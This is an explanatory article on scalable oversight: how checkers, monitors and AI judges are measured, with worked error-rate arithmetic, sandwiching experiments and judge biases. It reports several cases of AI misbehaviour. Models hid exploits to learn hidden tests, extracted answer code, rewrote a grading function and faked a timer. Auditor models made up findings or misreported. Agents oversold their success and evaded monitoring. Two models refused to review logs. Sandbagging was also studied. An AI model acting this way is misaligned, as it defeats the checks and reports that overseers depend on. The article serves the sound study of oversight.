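# Scalable oversight: checking AI outputs cheaply and reliably, and judging whether test results will hold

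## What is being checked, and why checking gets harder

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems well on work that people cannot check directly or in sufficient quantity. It is a branch of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend. Researchers have used the term since at least 2016, when the standard example was an imaginary robot that cleaned offices. The problem now arises with large language models, which produce text and computer code, and with agents, which are language models that use tools such as a web browser and work through a task over many steps.

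A checker is any person, model, program or procedure that decides whether an output is good. The judge is the person or model that gives the final verdict, with or without help from other models. Ground truth is the correct verdict, which comes from an answer key, an experiment or careful expert review. Checkers matter most where ground truth is missing or too expensive to obtain every time, which is also where it is hardest to find out how good a checker is.

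### Three occasions for checking

Developers check a model's work while they train it, before they release it, and once people are using it.

When a model is trained by reinforcement learning, it produces an output, a checker scores it, and an algorithm uses the score as a reward, adjusting the model so that outputs like the high-scoring ones become more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people typically compare pairs of outputs, and a second model learns to predict their preferences and then scores outputs in their place. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), the reward comes from a model's verdicts, and in reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), it comes from a program that, for example, compares an answer with a key or runs code against tests.

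All of these methods push the model towards whatever the checker scores highly, including outputs it scores highly by mistake. Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting such mistakes instead of doing the task well. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with its cleaning robot. If the robot earns reward for seeing no mess, it can close its eyes. If it earns reward for using bleach, because good cleaning tends to use a lot of it, it can pour the bleach down the drain. A checker that errs once in a hundred cases may do little harm if nothing pushes the model towards that case. But if the error earns a high score, training can lead the model to repeat it thousands of times.

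Before release, the developer or an outside evaluator runs the model on a set of tasks and reports a score, which informs a decision about the whole system. Reward hacking can make this score unreliable too. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same agent setup. In one case the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another it extracted concealed source code that detailed the expected answer. The score depended heavily on how METR detected and counted such runs. METR adds that an evaluation's prompts can also affect how often a model cheats. METR did the work under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published summary.

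The most familiar kind of checking is review of outputs in use, as when an engineer reads a code change or an editor reads a draft. Agents make this review harder. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trustworthy Agentic AI* that agents act over sequences of steps in which errors compound, and that a fault may persist for many steps between human checkpoints. A person can usually correct a chatbot's false statement afterward, but the same error in an agent with access to a bank account may lead to a payment that is hard to reverse, so a check needs to catch it before the agent acts.

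### When checking is easier than producing

Overseeing work can take less effort than doing it because checking an answer is often easier than producing one. Solving a Sudoku takes many trials, while checking a filled-in grid takes one look at each row, column and box. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives mathematical examples. Proving that a large number is prime takes a lot of computation, but that computation can produce a certificate that another computer can verify quickly. For some optimisation problems, a powerful machine finds the best solution and a phone can confirm it is the best.

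Other tasks are no easier to check than to do. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of adding two 900-digit numbers, where checking the answer takes about as much work as doing the addition. Checking can also take far longer than producing. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits a population would take years. Similarly, an agent can write a research plan in minutes, but if the experiments take a year, a reviewer who must decide today can assess only whether the plan looks sensible.

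Approving an output is also usually harder than rejecting it, because approval usually amounts to a claim that the output has no serious fault. Cook notes that one example is enough to show that something exists, whereas showing that nothing of the kind exists means ruling out every possibility. In security, one working attack proves that a program has a flaw, but a program that survives a hundred attacks may still have one.

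People can make checking easier by preparing for it. Wei's examples are an answer key for a mathematics competition and test cases for a programming problem. Someone has to prepare these, but only once per task instead of once per answer. This helps as long as the key is right and the tests cover what matters. The model must also be unable to get at them, as GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour shows.

Tasks can be hard to check for several different reasons. Nardo (2026), in *9 kinds of hard-to-verify tasks*, compares dividing tasks into easy and hard to verify with dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens, since the second group in each case includes many different kinds. *Benchmarking Real Work*, an essay on capability tests, calls a task "fuzzy" when it is hard to evaluate, either because the goal is unclear or because it is hard to tell whether a clear goal has been met. A larger budget helps with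 many tasks that have clear goals, but it helps much less when reviewers disagree about what they are looking for.

How checkable a task looks also depends on the quality of the attempts. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes giving one research-reproduction task to 12 models from a three-year span. The earliest models came nowhere near a correct result, so a check would have found nothing to score and the task would have looked uncheckable. Once the attempts improved, partial progress could be scored.

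These differences shape what AI systems become good at. Wei proposes a "verifier's law": the easier it is to verify solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to solve it. Verification is easiest when everyone agrees what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the verdict tracks quality closely, and solutions can be ranked instead of merely passed or failed. Wei's evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and have since been solved. But Wei also notes that benchmarks that are hard to verify struggle to become popular, so the sample is selected. There is independent support for the weaker claim that AI tends to improve faster where answers are easy to verify. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the research group Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where programs can verify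 answers automatically, and warned that the speed-up may not extend to work that is harder to check.

### Scarce supervision and outmatched supervisors

Expert checking quickly becomes unaffordable. Suppose a company's agents write 10,000 technical reports, and an expert needs 30 minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take 5,000 hours, or nearly three experts working full time for a year at 1,800 hours each. Having a second expert independently check every report would double the time. Checking only one report in twenty would take 250 hours but leave 9,500 reports unread, so the company would have to either infer their quality from the sample or give them to a cheaper checker.

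All this assumes that an expert can judge a report correctly in 30 minutes. If the reports are too difficult for the expert to judge, the 5,000 hours of checking will produce 10,000 unreliable verdicts.

The two most cited definitions of scalable oversight correspond to these two troubles. Amodei and colleagues defined it as ensuring safe behaviour "even given limited access to the true objective function". The objective function is the formal measure of success that a system learns to maximise. In their account, the designer knows the right measure, or can at least consult a person, but can't do so often. Their example is a cleaning robot that should throw away stray candy wrappers but put aside stray phones. Asking the office staff whether they have lost anything would be a check on this, but nobody can ask them after every item. The designer cares about how satisfied a user would be after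 examining the office for hours, but training has to rely on a quick look for visible dirt.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mainly proposes semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent is judged on all its attempts but sees its reward on only a small fraction of them, a random 10% in one suggested experiment. The agent has to learn which easily observed signals predict the real reward, and when they stop predicting it. According to the paper, reliable but rare checks should discourage some deception. If the agent sweeps a mess under the rug, the user's first impression improves but the detailed evaluation doesn't, so the agent can no longer use that impression to predict its reward.

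In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) attributed the difficulty of oversight to supervisors' limited abilities rather than a limited budget. They were concerned with AI that may "outperform us on most skills relevant to the task at hand". Supervision, which can include labels, rewards or critiques, has to stay reliable when a model knows important things its supervisors don't, or when it is deliberately misleading them. They regarded RLHF as a starting point that needs further development. Because no system broadly exceeded human abilities at the time, they proposed studying the problem through sandwiching, which uses tasks where the model is more capable than its overseers but less capable than experts who know the correct answers.

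For Amodei and colleagues, supervisors can judge an output correctly but can do so only a limited number of times, so the task is to use those checks well. For Bowman and colleagues, a supervisor may misjudge an output however long they study it. Hiring more reviewers eases the first problem but does little for the second, where reviewers need help with the judgement itself. Debate, where two models argue before a judge, is meant to provide that help, as are amplification and recursive reward modelling, where models assist the people who supervise other models. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) includes both problems, citing the cost of frequent human evaluation and the complexity of what people must evaluate. The *Scalable Oversight* page on the forum LessWrong, last edited in April 2026, follows Bowman and colleagues by defining the goal as reliable supervision of AIs "even as they become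 smarter than humans".

In practice the two are hard to separate, because an expert who could understand a report in a day may not be able to understand it in half an hour. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that the volume of output may overwhelm reviewers long before its content exceeds expert understanding. In leading open-source AI projects, they found more code and fewer human review comments per line. This evidence is only suggestive, since comments could also become rarer because the code is cleaner or automated reviewers catch faults first.

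### What agents work on in late 2026

The argument from volume has become stronger during 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, according to Bodkin and colleagues. Anthropic also reported that, as of August, its model Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Bodkin and colleagues object that a person can do all three without understanding the result. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI's research organisation uses 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour. If a person needed a third of a day to check each agent-workday, checking would fill their whole day.

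The tasks are getting longer too. METR rates a task by how long people need to finish it, then estimates the length of task a model can complete. In its 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR extended its task suite to much longer and more open-ended work. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

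Results on the laboratories' own work are more modest. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports, from OpenAI's November figures, that the company's agents complete 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks unaided. They succeed at 79% of jobs that involve checking on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). Fortune (2026) reported in September that more than half of the successful tasks on which OpenAI's agents spent four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

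Models still do worse on tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 rate "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, while models a year earlier were "clearly below" it. Reviewers therefore face more of this work, which takes a lot of effort to check, as models get better at it.

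### Two separate questions

Anyone who relies on checked work assumes both that the verdict is right and that a score from a limited number of tests holds for untested cases.

Suppose the company above draws 200 of its 10,000 reports at random and its checker accepts 190, or 95%. The checker's accuracy determines whether those 190 deserved acceptance, and the sample determines whether 95% is a fair estimate for the other 9,800. Next year the agents will write about different subjects, and whether the estimate still holds will depend on how closely the new reports resemble the old ones. Testing 2,000 reports instead of 200 would not reveal a fault that the checker overlooks every time, and even a panel of the best experts could not tell the company how the agents perform on subjects missing from the sample.

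A program that looks only at the final answer would give GPT-5.6 Sol the wrong verdict, marking the task as solved when the model had extracted an expected answer. Even when every verdict is correct, test results may not hold on real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for its employees, not even the two models at the top of its index of benchmark results. One possible reason, suggested in *Benchmarking Real Work*, is that existing test suites contain too few fuzzy tasks, while long software projects are full of them.

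The size of the gap is uncertain. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that the task lengths implied by benchmarks, at 80% success, are 33 times those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times those in Google's. The benchmark figures are projected from general capability scores onto METR's scale, so some of the difference may come from the projection. Even a much smaller gap would matter to someone deciding which work to leave unreviewed. Any such comparison also depends on correct verdicts on both sides, because a score is a count of the checker's verdicts and includes any errors in them.

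## Measuring a checker before relying on it

To measure how often a checker errs, a tester needs cases whose correct verdicts are already known. The tester collects such cases, adds some with planted faults, and runs the checker without showing it the answers. The tester then counts the bad outputs that the checker passed separately from the good outputs that it flagged, because the two errors have different consequences and a combined score can look good even when one of them is common.

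### Collecting the cases

Test cases are most informative when they come from the work the checker will later face and experts have had enough time to judge them. The company with 10,000 technical reports could draw a few hundred at random and pay for a thorough review of each. But if only 1% of reports are bad, a sample of 300 will contain about three bad ones, too few to estimate a miss rate. Testers can look for more bad cases where faults are likely, for example among runs with suspiciously high scores, or they can plant faults themselves.

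A tester can plant a fault by changing a figure in a sound report, breaking a line of working code, or training a model to misbehave. The tester then knows the answer in advance, though it helps to confirm that the fault took hold. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, by two teams at Anthropic, describes training a model to exploit errors in the reward models that score outputs in RLHF. The researchers verified in separate tests that the model did this in new situations, and they asked teams who did not know the objective to investigate the model.

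Planted faults may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones. *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, found that one monitor's miss rate ranged from 0.2% to 23% depending on how the testers generated the harmful transcripts.

The set also needs plenty of clean cases, because a checker that flags everything gets a perfect score on a set of only faulty outputs. This is a practical concern with AI checkers. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained models to investigate other models. When rewarded for alarming findings or for identifying a planted behaviour, these auditors learned to make up findings or to state conclusions they had not established. Comparing pairs of investigations gave a more robust reward, but the researchers still had to add targets with no planted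 behaviour to keep false positives low.

Some checking does not divide into cases. An investigator reading a large set of logs, for example, has to decide what counts as a finding. *How good are slop-vestigators* tested models on this kind of investigation, into the activity of a swarm of AI agents, and scored them against a rubric of findings. The best models covered 51% of the rubric. Because a rubric includes only known findings, the models could have found a smaller share of all the findings.

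### Counting the errors

Recall is the share of bad outputs that the checker flags. The false-positive rate is the share of good outputs that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are bad, which is what matters to the person who reads them.

Suppose a company has 10,000 transcripts, each recording what an agent wrote and did during one run, and 1% of them are bad. Its checker has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%, so it flags 80 of the 100 bad transcripts and 495 of the 9,900 good ones. Only 80 of the 575 flagged transcripts are bad, which gives the checker a precision of 14%. Precision is this low because good transcripts outnumber bad ones by 99 to 1, so even a 5% false-positive rate produces far more false alarms than real ones.

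This does not show up in plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct. The checker gives 9,485 correct verdicts out of 10,000, or 94.9%. A checker that never flagged anything would catch no faults, yet it would give 9,900 correct verdicts, or 99%.

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is a single score that avoids this trap. It uses the counts of true positives (TP, bad outputs flagged), false positives (FP, good outputs flagged), true negatives (TN, good outputs passed) and false negatives (FN, bad outputs passed):

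MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

A perfect checker scores 1, one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0, and one that is always wrong scores −1. If a checker never flags anything, the formula divides zero by zero, and the score is 0 by convention. The company's checker scores 0.32.

The MCC still depends on how common the fault is (the base rate). The table shows results for the same checker, with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, on sets of 10,000 transcripts with different shares of bad ones.

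| Share that is bad | True alarms | False alarms | Precision | Accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 250 | 94% | 87.5% | 0.76 |
| 10% | 800 | 450 | 64% | 93.5% | 0.68 |
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% | 94.9% | 0.32 |
| 0.1% | 8 | about 500 | 1.6% | 95.0% | 0.11 |

Test sets often contain a far higher proportion of faults than real work does, because testers need enough faults to measure recall. A precision of 94% on a test set that is half faulty is therefore a poor guide to precision in use. Recall and the false-positive rate stay the same when the proportion of faults changes, provided that the good and bad cases each resemble those in the test. These are the figures to ask for, because together they let anyone calculate precision for their own base rate.

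Many checkers give a score, and a person chooses the threshold above which an output is flagged. A lower threshold catches more faults and raises more false alarms. To compare such checkers fairly, researchers often fix the false-positive rate, commonly at 5%, and report recall at that rate.

### How well AI auditors do on METR's transcripts

METR had been using language models to look for cheating in its evaluations but had no ground truth to test them against. METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) was meant to provide it. MALT contains 10,919 transcripts from 21 models working on 403 tasks, mostly in software and research. Contractors and METR staff reviewed 2,690 of the transcripts by hand. Of these, 1,014 were benign and 1,676 showed at least one labelled behaviour.

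The two main behaviours are reward hacking and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). The 103 examples of reward hacking are natural. METR found them through anomalous scores, keyword searches and some automated classification, then reviewed each one. It also searched for natural sandbagging but found only weak candidates, such as models giving up early with plenty of resources left, and these may have innocent explanations.

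METR produced sandbagging by instructing Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform in various ways without getting caught. The model often mentioned in its reasoning that it was following instructions, which would have revealed the sandbagging, so METR had a second model edit those remarks out. It ran every reasoning trace through the same editing step, including those from unprompted runs, so that signs of editing would not identify the prompted ones. The 1,505 prompted runs make up about 90% of the transcripts with a labelled behaviour.

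METR then asked several models to score each transcript from 0 to 10. At a 5% false-positive rate, which produced about as many false alarms as METR's staff could review during an evaluation, the best monitors caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging. Hiding the agent's reasoning made little difference for reward hacking, since the cheating code was still visible, but noticeably reduced detection of sandbagging. In one of the surprising misses, an agent replaced the clock that the scoring program read, so that its code appeared to run 1,000 times faster. OpenAI's o4-mini scored that run 0 and reported that the agent had not manipulated any timers.

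Hall and Thompson (2026) repeated METR's tests a year later in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*. METR had used AI agents to read most of the evidence when it investigated an incident at the company Hugging Face, and this prompted the study. The auditors were two models from the original study, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and three newer ones, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Hall and Thompson kept their prompt close to METR's to make the results comparable. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to review the logs. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have worked, but a company using either model with this prompt would have received no verdicts.

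At a 5% false-positive rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news summary of the study, reports that GPT-5 caught 98% of the reward hacking and gives a range of 71% to 81% for sandbagging. Every auditor caught a run in which OpenAI's o3, asked to build a system for solving a programming problem, instead changed the grading function so that every submission would pass. Reward hacking detection appears to have improved on METR's 87%, but sandbagging detection has barely changed from 78%. METR had only about a hundred natural examples of reward hacking, though, so its 87% could plausibly have been anywhere from 80% to 92%.

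METR's examples give two reasons to expect lower recall on real work. The prompted examples are often obvious, and METR warns that a model could sandbag more subtly, for example by imitating a weaker model, in a way that no single transcript would reveal. The natural examples were found through keyword searches and odd scores, so they probably underrepresent cheating that left neither trace. However, METR made little effort to improve its prompts, and better ones might raise recall.

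MALT also shows how errors in the ground truth affect a checker's measured performance. Besides the reviewed runs, it has 8,229 that METR presumes are benign but did not check by hand, and METR expects about 6% of those labels to be wrong. If a tester treated all 8,229 as benign, a perfect checker would flag the roughly 490 mislabelled runs and appear to have a false-positive rate of 6%. For this reason, METR reports its monitoring results only on the reviewed runs.

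MALT's transcripts come from test tasks, so Hall and Thompson added a second dataset containing only risky behaviour by agents working for real users. Overall, they conclude that such auditors look extremely useful for assessing how common misbehaviour is, but do not look feasible where catching nearly every instance is very important. The arithmetic for the 10,000 transcripts supports both conclusions.

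### Estimating how common a fault is

A checker with known error rates can measure a fault's frequency even when most of its alarms are false. Let p be the true share of bad outputs, r the recall and f the false-positive rate. The share of outputs that the checker flags, q, consists of true alarms and false ones:

q = r × p + f × (1 − p)

The user can count q and knows r and f from testing, so the only unknown is p:

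p = (q − f) / (r − f)

In the example, the checker flagged 575 of 10,000 transcripts, so q is 0.0575. The estimate is (0.0575 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.01, or 1%. This matches the true rate, even though the checker missed a fifth of the faults and 86% of its alarms were false. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

But the estimate is very sensitive to the false-positive rate. Suppose the true rate on these transcripts is 6%, but the user still believes it is 5%. The checker now flags 80 bad transcripts and 594 good ones, so q is 0.0674, and the formula gives (0.0674 − 0.05) / 0.75, or about 2.3%. An error of one percentage point in the false-positive rate has more than doubled the estimate. If the true rate were 4%, the formula would give a negative share of bad transcripts, which would at least alert the user that something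 was wrong.

A checker's estimated false-positive rate can easily be off by one percentage point. If a checker flags 5% of 1,014 clean runs, the number METR reviewed, its true false-positive rate could be between about 3.8% and 6.5% because of chance. The rate can shift further when the checker is used on new kinds of work. A small sample of human verdicts on that work can help correct the estimate.

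When faults are rare, mistakes about recall distort the estimate less than mistakes about the false-positive rate. If the checker really caught 60% of bad transcripts instead of 80%, the estimate would be 0.7% instead of 1%. Mistakes about the false-positive rate matter much less when faults are common. If 20% of transcripts were bad and the false-positive rate were really 6% instead of 5%, the estimate would be 21%.

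So the method works when the gap between the flag rate and the false-positive rate is large compared with the uncertainty in the false-positive rate. For example, in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce used a language model to examine 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, some from a public dataset called SWE-chat and some from Transluce's own work. They looked for agents that oversold their success and for agents that weakened monitoring or review without permission. In SWE-chat, they found severe overselling in 1.8% of sessions and severe evasion of monitoring in 1.9%. In Transluce's own sessions, the figures were 0.1% and 0.0%.

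A 2% flag rate would be meaningless if the checker wrongly flagged 5% of harmless sessions. But the judge flagged no more than 0.1% of Transluce's sessions, so its false alarms there can't have exceeded that rate. Unless SWE-chat's sessions confuse the judge much more, most of the 2% is probably real. The number of misses is harder to assess. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* refined the judge's instructions partly by running it on 100 random sessions, checking the cases it flagged as severe, and comparing its verdicts with a small hand-labelled set. A hundred random sessions would contain only about two severe cases of each kind, and checking the flagged ones reveals false alarms but not misses. If the judge caught only half of the severe cases of monitor evasion, the true rate would be nearer 3.8%.

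The correction estimates how many bad transcripts there are but doesn't identify them. In the example, about 20 remain among the 9,425 that the checker passed. The total is enough for a company that wants to know whether its agents are cheating more often than last year. But if the agents could delete a customer's database, the company might need to find those 20, since a single bad run could do the damage.

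Lowering the threshold to find those 20 would add many false alarms. If it raised recall to 95% and the false-positive rate to 20%, the checker would catch 15 more bad transcripts but raise 1,485 more false alarms, or 99 for every extra catch. It would still miss five bad transcripts. In its summary of the audit study, OpenTools gives a ratio of 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. A checker with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate would produce that ratio if 4% of transcripts had a fault. If faults were rarer, there would be more false alarms per catch.

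An imperfect checker is still useful for deciding what people should read first. Reviewers who read the 575 flagged transcripts find 80 bad ones, compared with about six if they read 575 at random.

### Sandwiching: testing overseers who lack the answers

All of this assumes that the tester knows the correct answers. When a model is more capable than its overseers, there may be nobody who does. Sandwiching makes this situation testable by using tasks where the model is more capable than the overseers but less capable than experts, who can supply the answers afterwards. Ajeya Cotra proposed the design in 2021, and Bowman and colleagues ran an experiment based on it in 2022.

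The overseers try to get reliable work out of the model by any method they like, but without help from the experts or anything experts have written. Once the overseers are satisfied, the experts evaluate the result. In Cotra's example, people without medical training try to make a language model give only sound medical advice, without consulting a clinician or the medical literature. If the method fails, the researchers revise it and start again. The aim is to find methods that succeed on the first attempt, since people overseeing a system more capable than any expert would have nobody to check their results.

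In the simplified 2022 experiment, Bowman and colleagues gave people multiple-choice questions and let them chat with an AI assistant that was often wrong. They used existing answer keys in place of the experts. The questions came from MMLU, a benchmark of school, university and professional exam questions, and QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension on stories of about 5,000 words. Participants had only five minutes per QuALITY question, too little time to read the story, so they depended on the assistant to find the relevant passages.

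| Accuracy | MMLU | QuALITY, five-minute limit |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Vote of four people with the model | 78% | 86% |
| Published estimates for experts | 90% | 94% |

People working with an unreliable model did better than either the people or the model alone. Individuals closed a little over half the gap between their unaided accuracy and the estimated accuracy of experts. Participants learned to trust the model on facts but not on arithmetic. Some asked about each answer in a new conversation to expose inconsistencies. With QuALITY, they asked for quotations they could look up in the story.

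The experiment was small, with four participants and 100 questions per condition for each task. The researchers excluded the best participant from each group of five because those two people did better unaided than the model did, and sandwiching requires participants who do worse than the model. The researchers also revealed the correct answer after every question, which helped participants learn which strategies worked. Overseers without ground truth would not have this feedback and would have to decide for themselves when a method was good enough to use.

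The answer keys exposed errors that the participants could not have seen. On the MMLU questions where the group's combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. Participants sometimes accepted false claims because the claims sounded plausible and were hard to check.

These figures come from a 2022 model, so they no longer describe current AI assistants. The design can still be used with much stronger models as long as some source of ground truth remains. Where no specialist outperforms the model, researchers can give overseers less time or information than the people who wrote the answer key had, as the five-minute limit did. This tests whether a method can make up for a known handicap. It is weaker evidence about overseers who fail because the reasoning is too hard for them, since anyone given the whole story and half an hour could have answered the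 QuALITY questions.

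## Using a language model as the judge

To use a language model as a judge, a user gives it a prompt containing the task, the output to be judged and a description of what counts as good, and the model returns a verdict. Small changes to this setup can change the verdict. When *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) replaced one prompt with another that had the same meaning, the majority verdict changed in 25% of cases. Error rates measured with one setup may therefore not hold for another, even with the same model.

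### Scoring one output or comparing two

A judge can score each output on its own or compare two and pick the better one. Scoring takes one call per output. Comparing every pair of n outputs takes n(n − 1)/2 calls, so ten outputs need 45 comparisons, or 90 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. *SCAN* (2025) proposes a way of evaluating models that avoids pairwise comparison because it takes so many calls, though the paper acknowledges that comparisons usually give more reliable results.

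Asking a judge model to compare two answers can reveal differences that don't show up when it scores them separately. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score answers to 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and two answers to the same prompt tied 67% of the time. Picking the top-scoring of four answers, with ties broken at random, achieved 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would bring over a random pick. On 7,000 pairs, asking GPT-5 directly which answer was better cut ties from 60% to 4% and raised the share of possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61%. About 500 of those pairs included a deliberately bad answer, so the 61% overstates how well comparison works, but both methods were tested on the same pairs.

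However, comparison did worse than scoring when judges had to compare every pair among four answers on a fixed budget, both with GPT-4.1-mini and in a small trial with GPT-5. *Who can we trust?* (2026) notes that comparisons can also be circular, with a judge preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, which leaves no clear winner. Using a better judge may help more than changing the format. Among five models that scored answers to the same 500 prompts, the captured improvement ranged from 19% for Llama-3.3-70B to 69% for GPT-5.2.

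A judge is also easier to distract when it compares two answers than when it scores each one separately. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, had open Llama and Qwen models judge pairs of answers, then rewrote the rejected answer to sound more confident, wordier or more flattering. When the models judged the pairs again, their preference flipped in about 35% of cases if they compared the answers and 9% if they scored them separately. In another test, both answers followed the formatting instructions equally well. Separate scores tied in 85% to 93% of cases, while judges comparing the answers declared a tie in 2% to 7%. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, found a similar weakness and reduced it by having the judge reason about each output separately before comparing them.

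These results are compatible because a forced choice brings out small differences that a coarse score hides, whether they are in quality or only in tone. Comparison is therefore useful for choosing among close attempts, but riskier when the model producing them has learned what the judge tends to pick. It also doesn't show whether either output is good enough to accept.

Sometimes a judge's scores rank papers correctly but are too high or too low. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) found that this explained the advantage of comparing papers over scoring them individually, since the advantage disappeared after the scores were recalibrated. In such cases, moving the acceptance threshold may take less compute than running comparisons.

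### Instructions, rubrics and reference answers

A general instruction, such as "rate this report from 1 to 10", leaves the judge to decide which criteria matter and how much. A rubric lists the criteria. Malaquias (2026), in *Prosa*, argues that combining many criteria into one number makes scores harder to reproduce and requires a strong judge, while giving a pass or fail on a single criterion is a simpler task. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) points out that separate verdicts also show the reader what went wrong, which a single score cannot do. However, checking ten criteria separately takes ten calls to the judge instead of one.

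A more detailed rubric does not always bring a judge's verdicts closer to those of people. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) cites research on essay scoring and instruction following in which examples and a separate call for each criterion tended to bring judges closer to human graders, while more complex rubrics tended to do the opposite. In the paper's own experiments, clarifying rubrics without human labels increased the judges' agreement with each other but not with people. Agreement between judges is therefore a poor test of a rubric, and a user needs at least some human verdicts for comparison.

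A rubric can also fail to determine a winner, for example when one answer is safer, the other is more concise, and the rubric doesn't rank those qualities. The judge may still name one. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) tested explicit rules for settling such conflicts, using criterion scores from people so that no model could misread an answer. For pairs that had no winner until the rules were added, the result differed from the human rater's overall choice 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% for pairs where no criteria conflicted. Writing down the trade-off lets others inspect it, but someone still has to check that it is the intended one.

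A reference answer lets the judge compare an output with a known solution instead of solving the problem itself. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) lists reference answers among the main ways to make verdicts more reliable. In an experiment from *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), the judge Qwen2.5-72B had no reference answers and marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's written answers as correct. The smaller model got only 41% right when the same questions were multiple choice. Multiple choice is normally easier, so the judge probably accepted many wrong answers.

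Someone has to write the reference answer, and the judge may need more than that answer to reach a verdict. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) explains that a judge grading students' mathematics must still assess the logic, notice missing steps and award partial credit.

### Tools and repeated votes

A judge without tools can read only what is in its prompt. Tools let it run code, look up a source or search a large set of files, but each verdict then takes more time and computation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, asked AI agents to trace 100 random messages to their authors in a collection of about 1,300 transcripts. For 93 of them, the agents found the exact action that produced the message. The investigation did not test agents without tools for comparison, but many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens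 (the word fragments that models process), so no judge could have read them all in one prompt.

Asking the same judge several times reduces random variation. Yagubyan had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare each pair of answers 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair differed from the majority. It took 11 votes for the majority to match the 50-vote result with 95% probability. These figures come from only 29 tasks. Both models are now old and the answers were deliberately close in quality, so a current judge on ordinary work may need fewer votes.

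The number of votes needed varies greatly between cases. On roughly three tasks in ten, each judge gave the same verdict all 50 times, so one vote would have been enough. Suppose instead that a judge's verdict varies and its votes are independent. If it gives its usual verdict 80% of the time, a majority of three votes will match that verdict 90% of the time, and a majority of five will match it 94% of the time. If it gives its usual verdict 60% of the time, a majority of 11 will match it only 75% of the time. Asking two or three times and sending the case to a person when the answers differ costs less than asking 11 times about everything. More votes won't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

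### Testing for known faults

Each of the best-known faults has a simple test.

| Fault | Test | Sign of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for position | Swap the two outputs and ask again | The verdict follows the position instead of the output |
| Preference for length | Pad an output without adding content | The padded version does better |
| Preference for its own outputs | Have it mark its own and other models' outputs, then compare with ground truth | It accepts more of its own errors than of other models' |
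| Inconsistency | Repeat the same request in a fresh conversation | The verdict changes |

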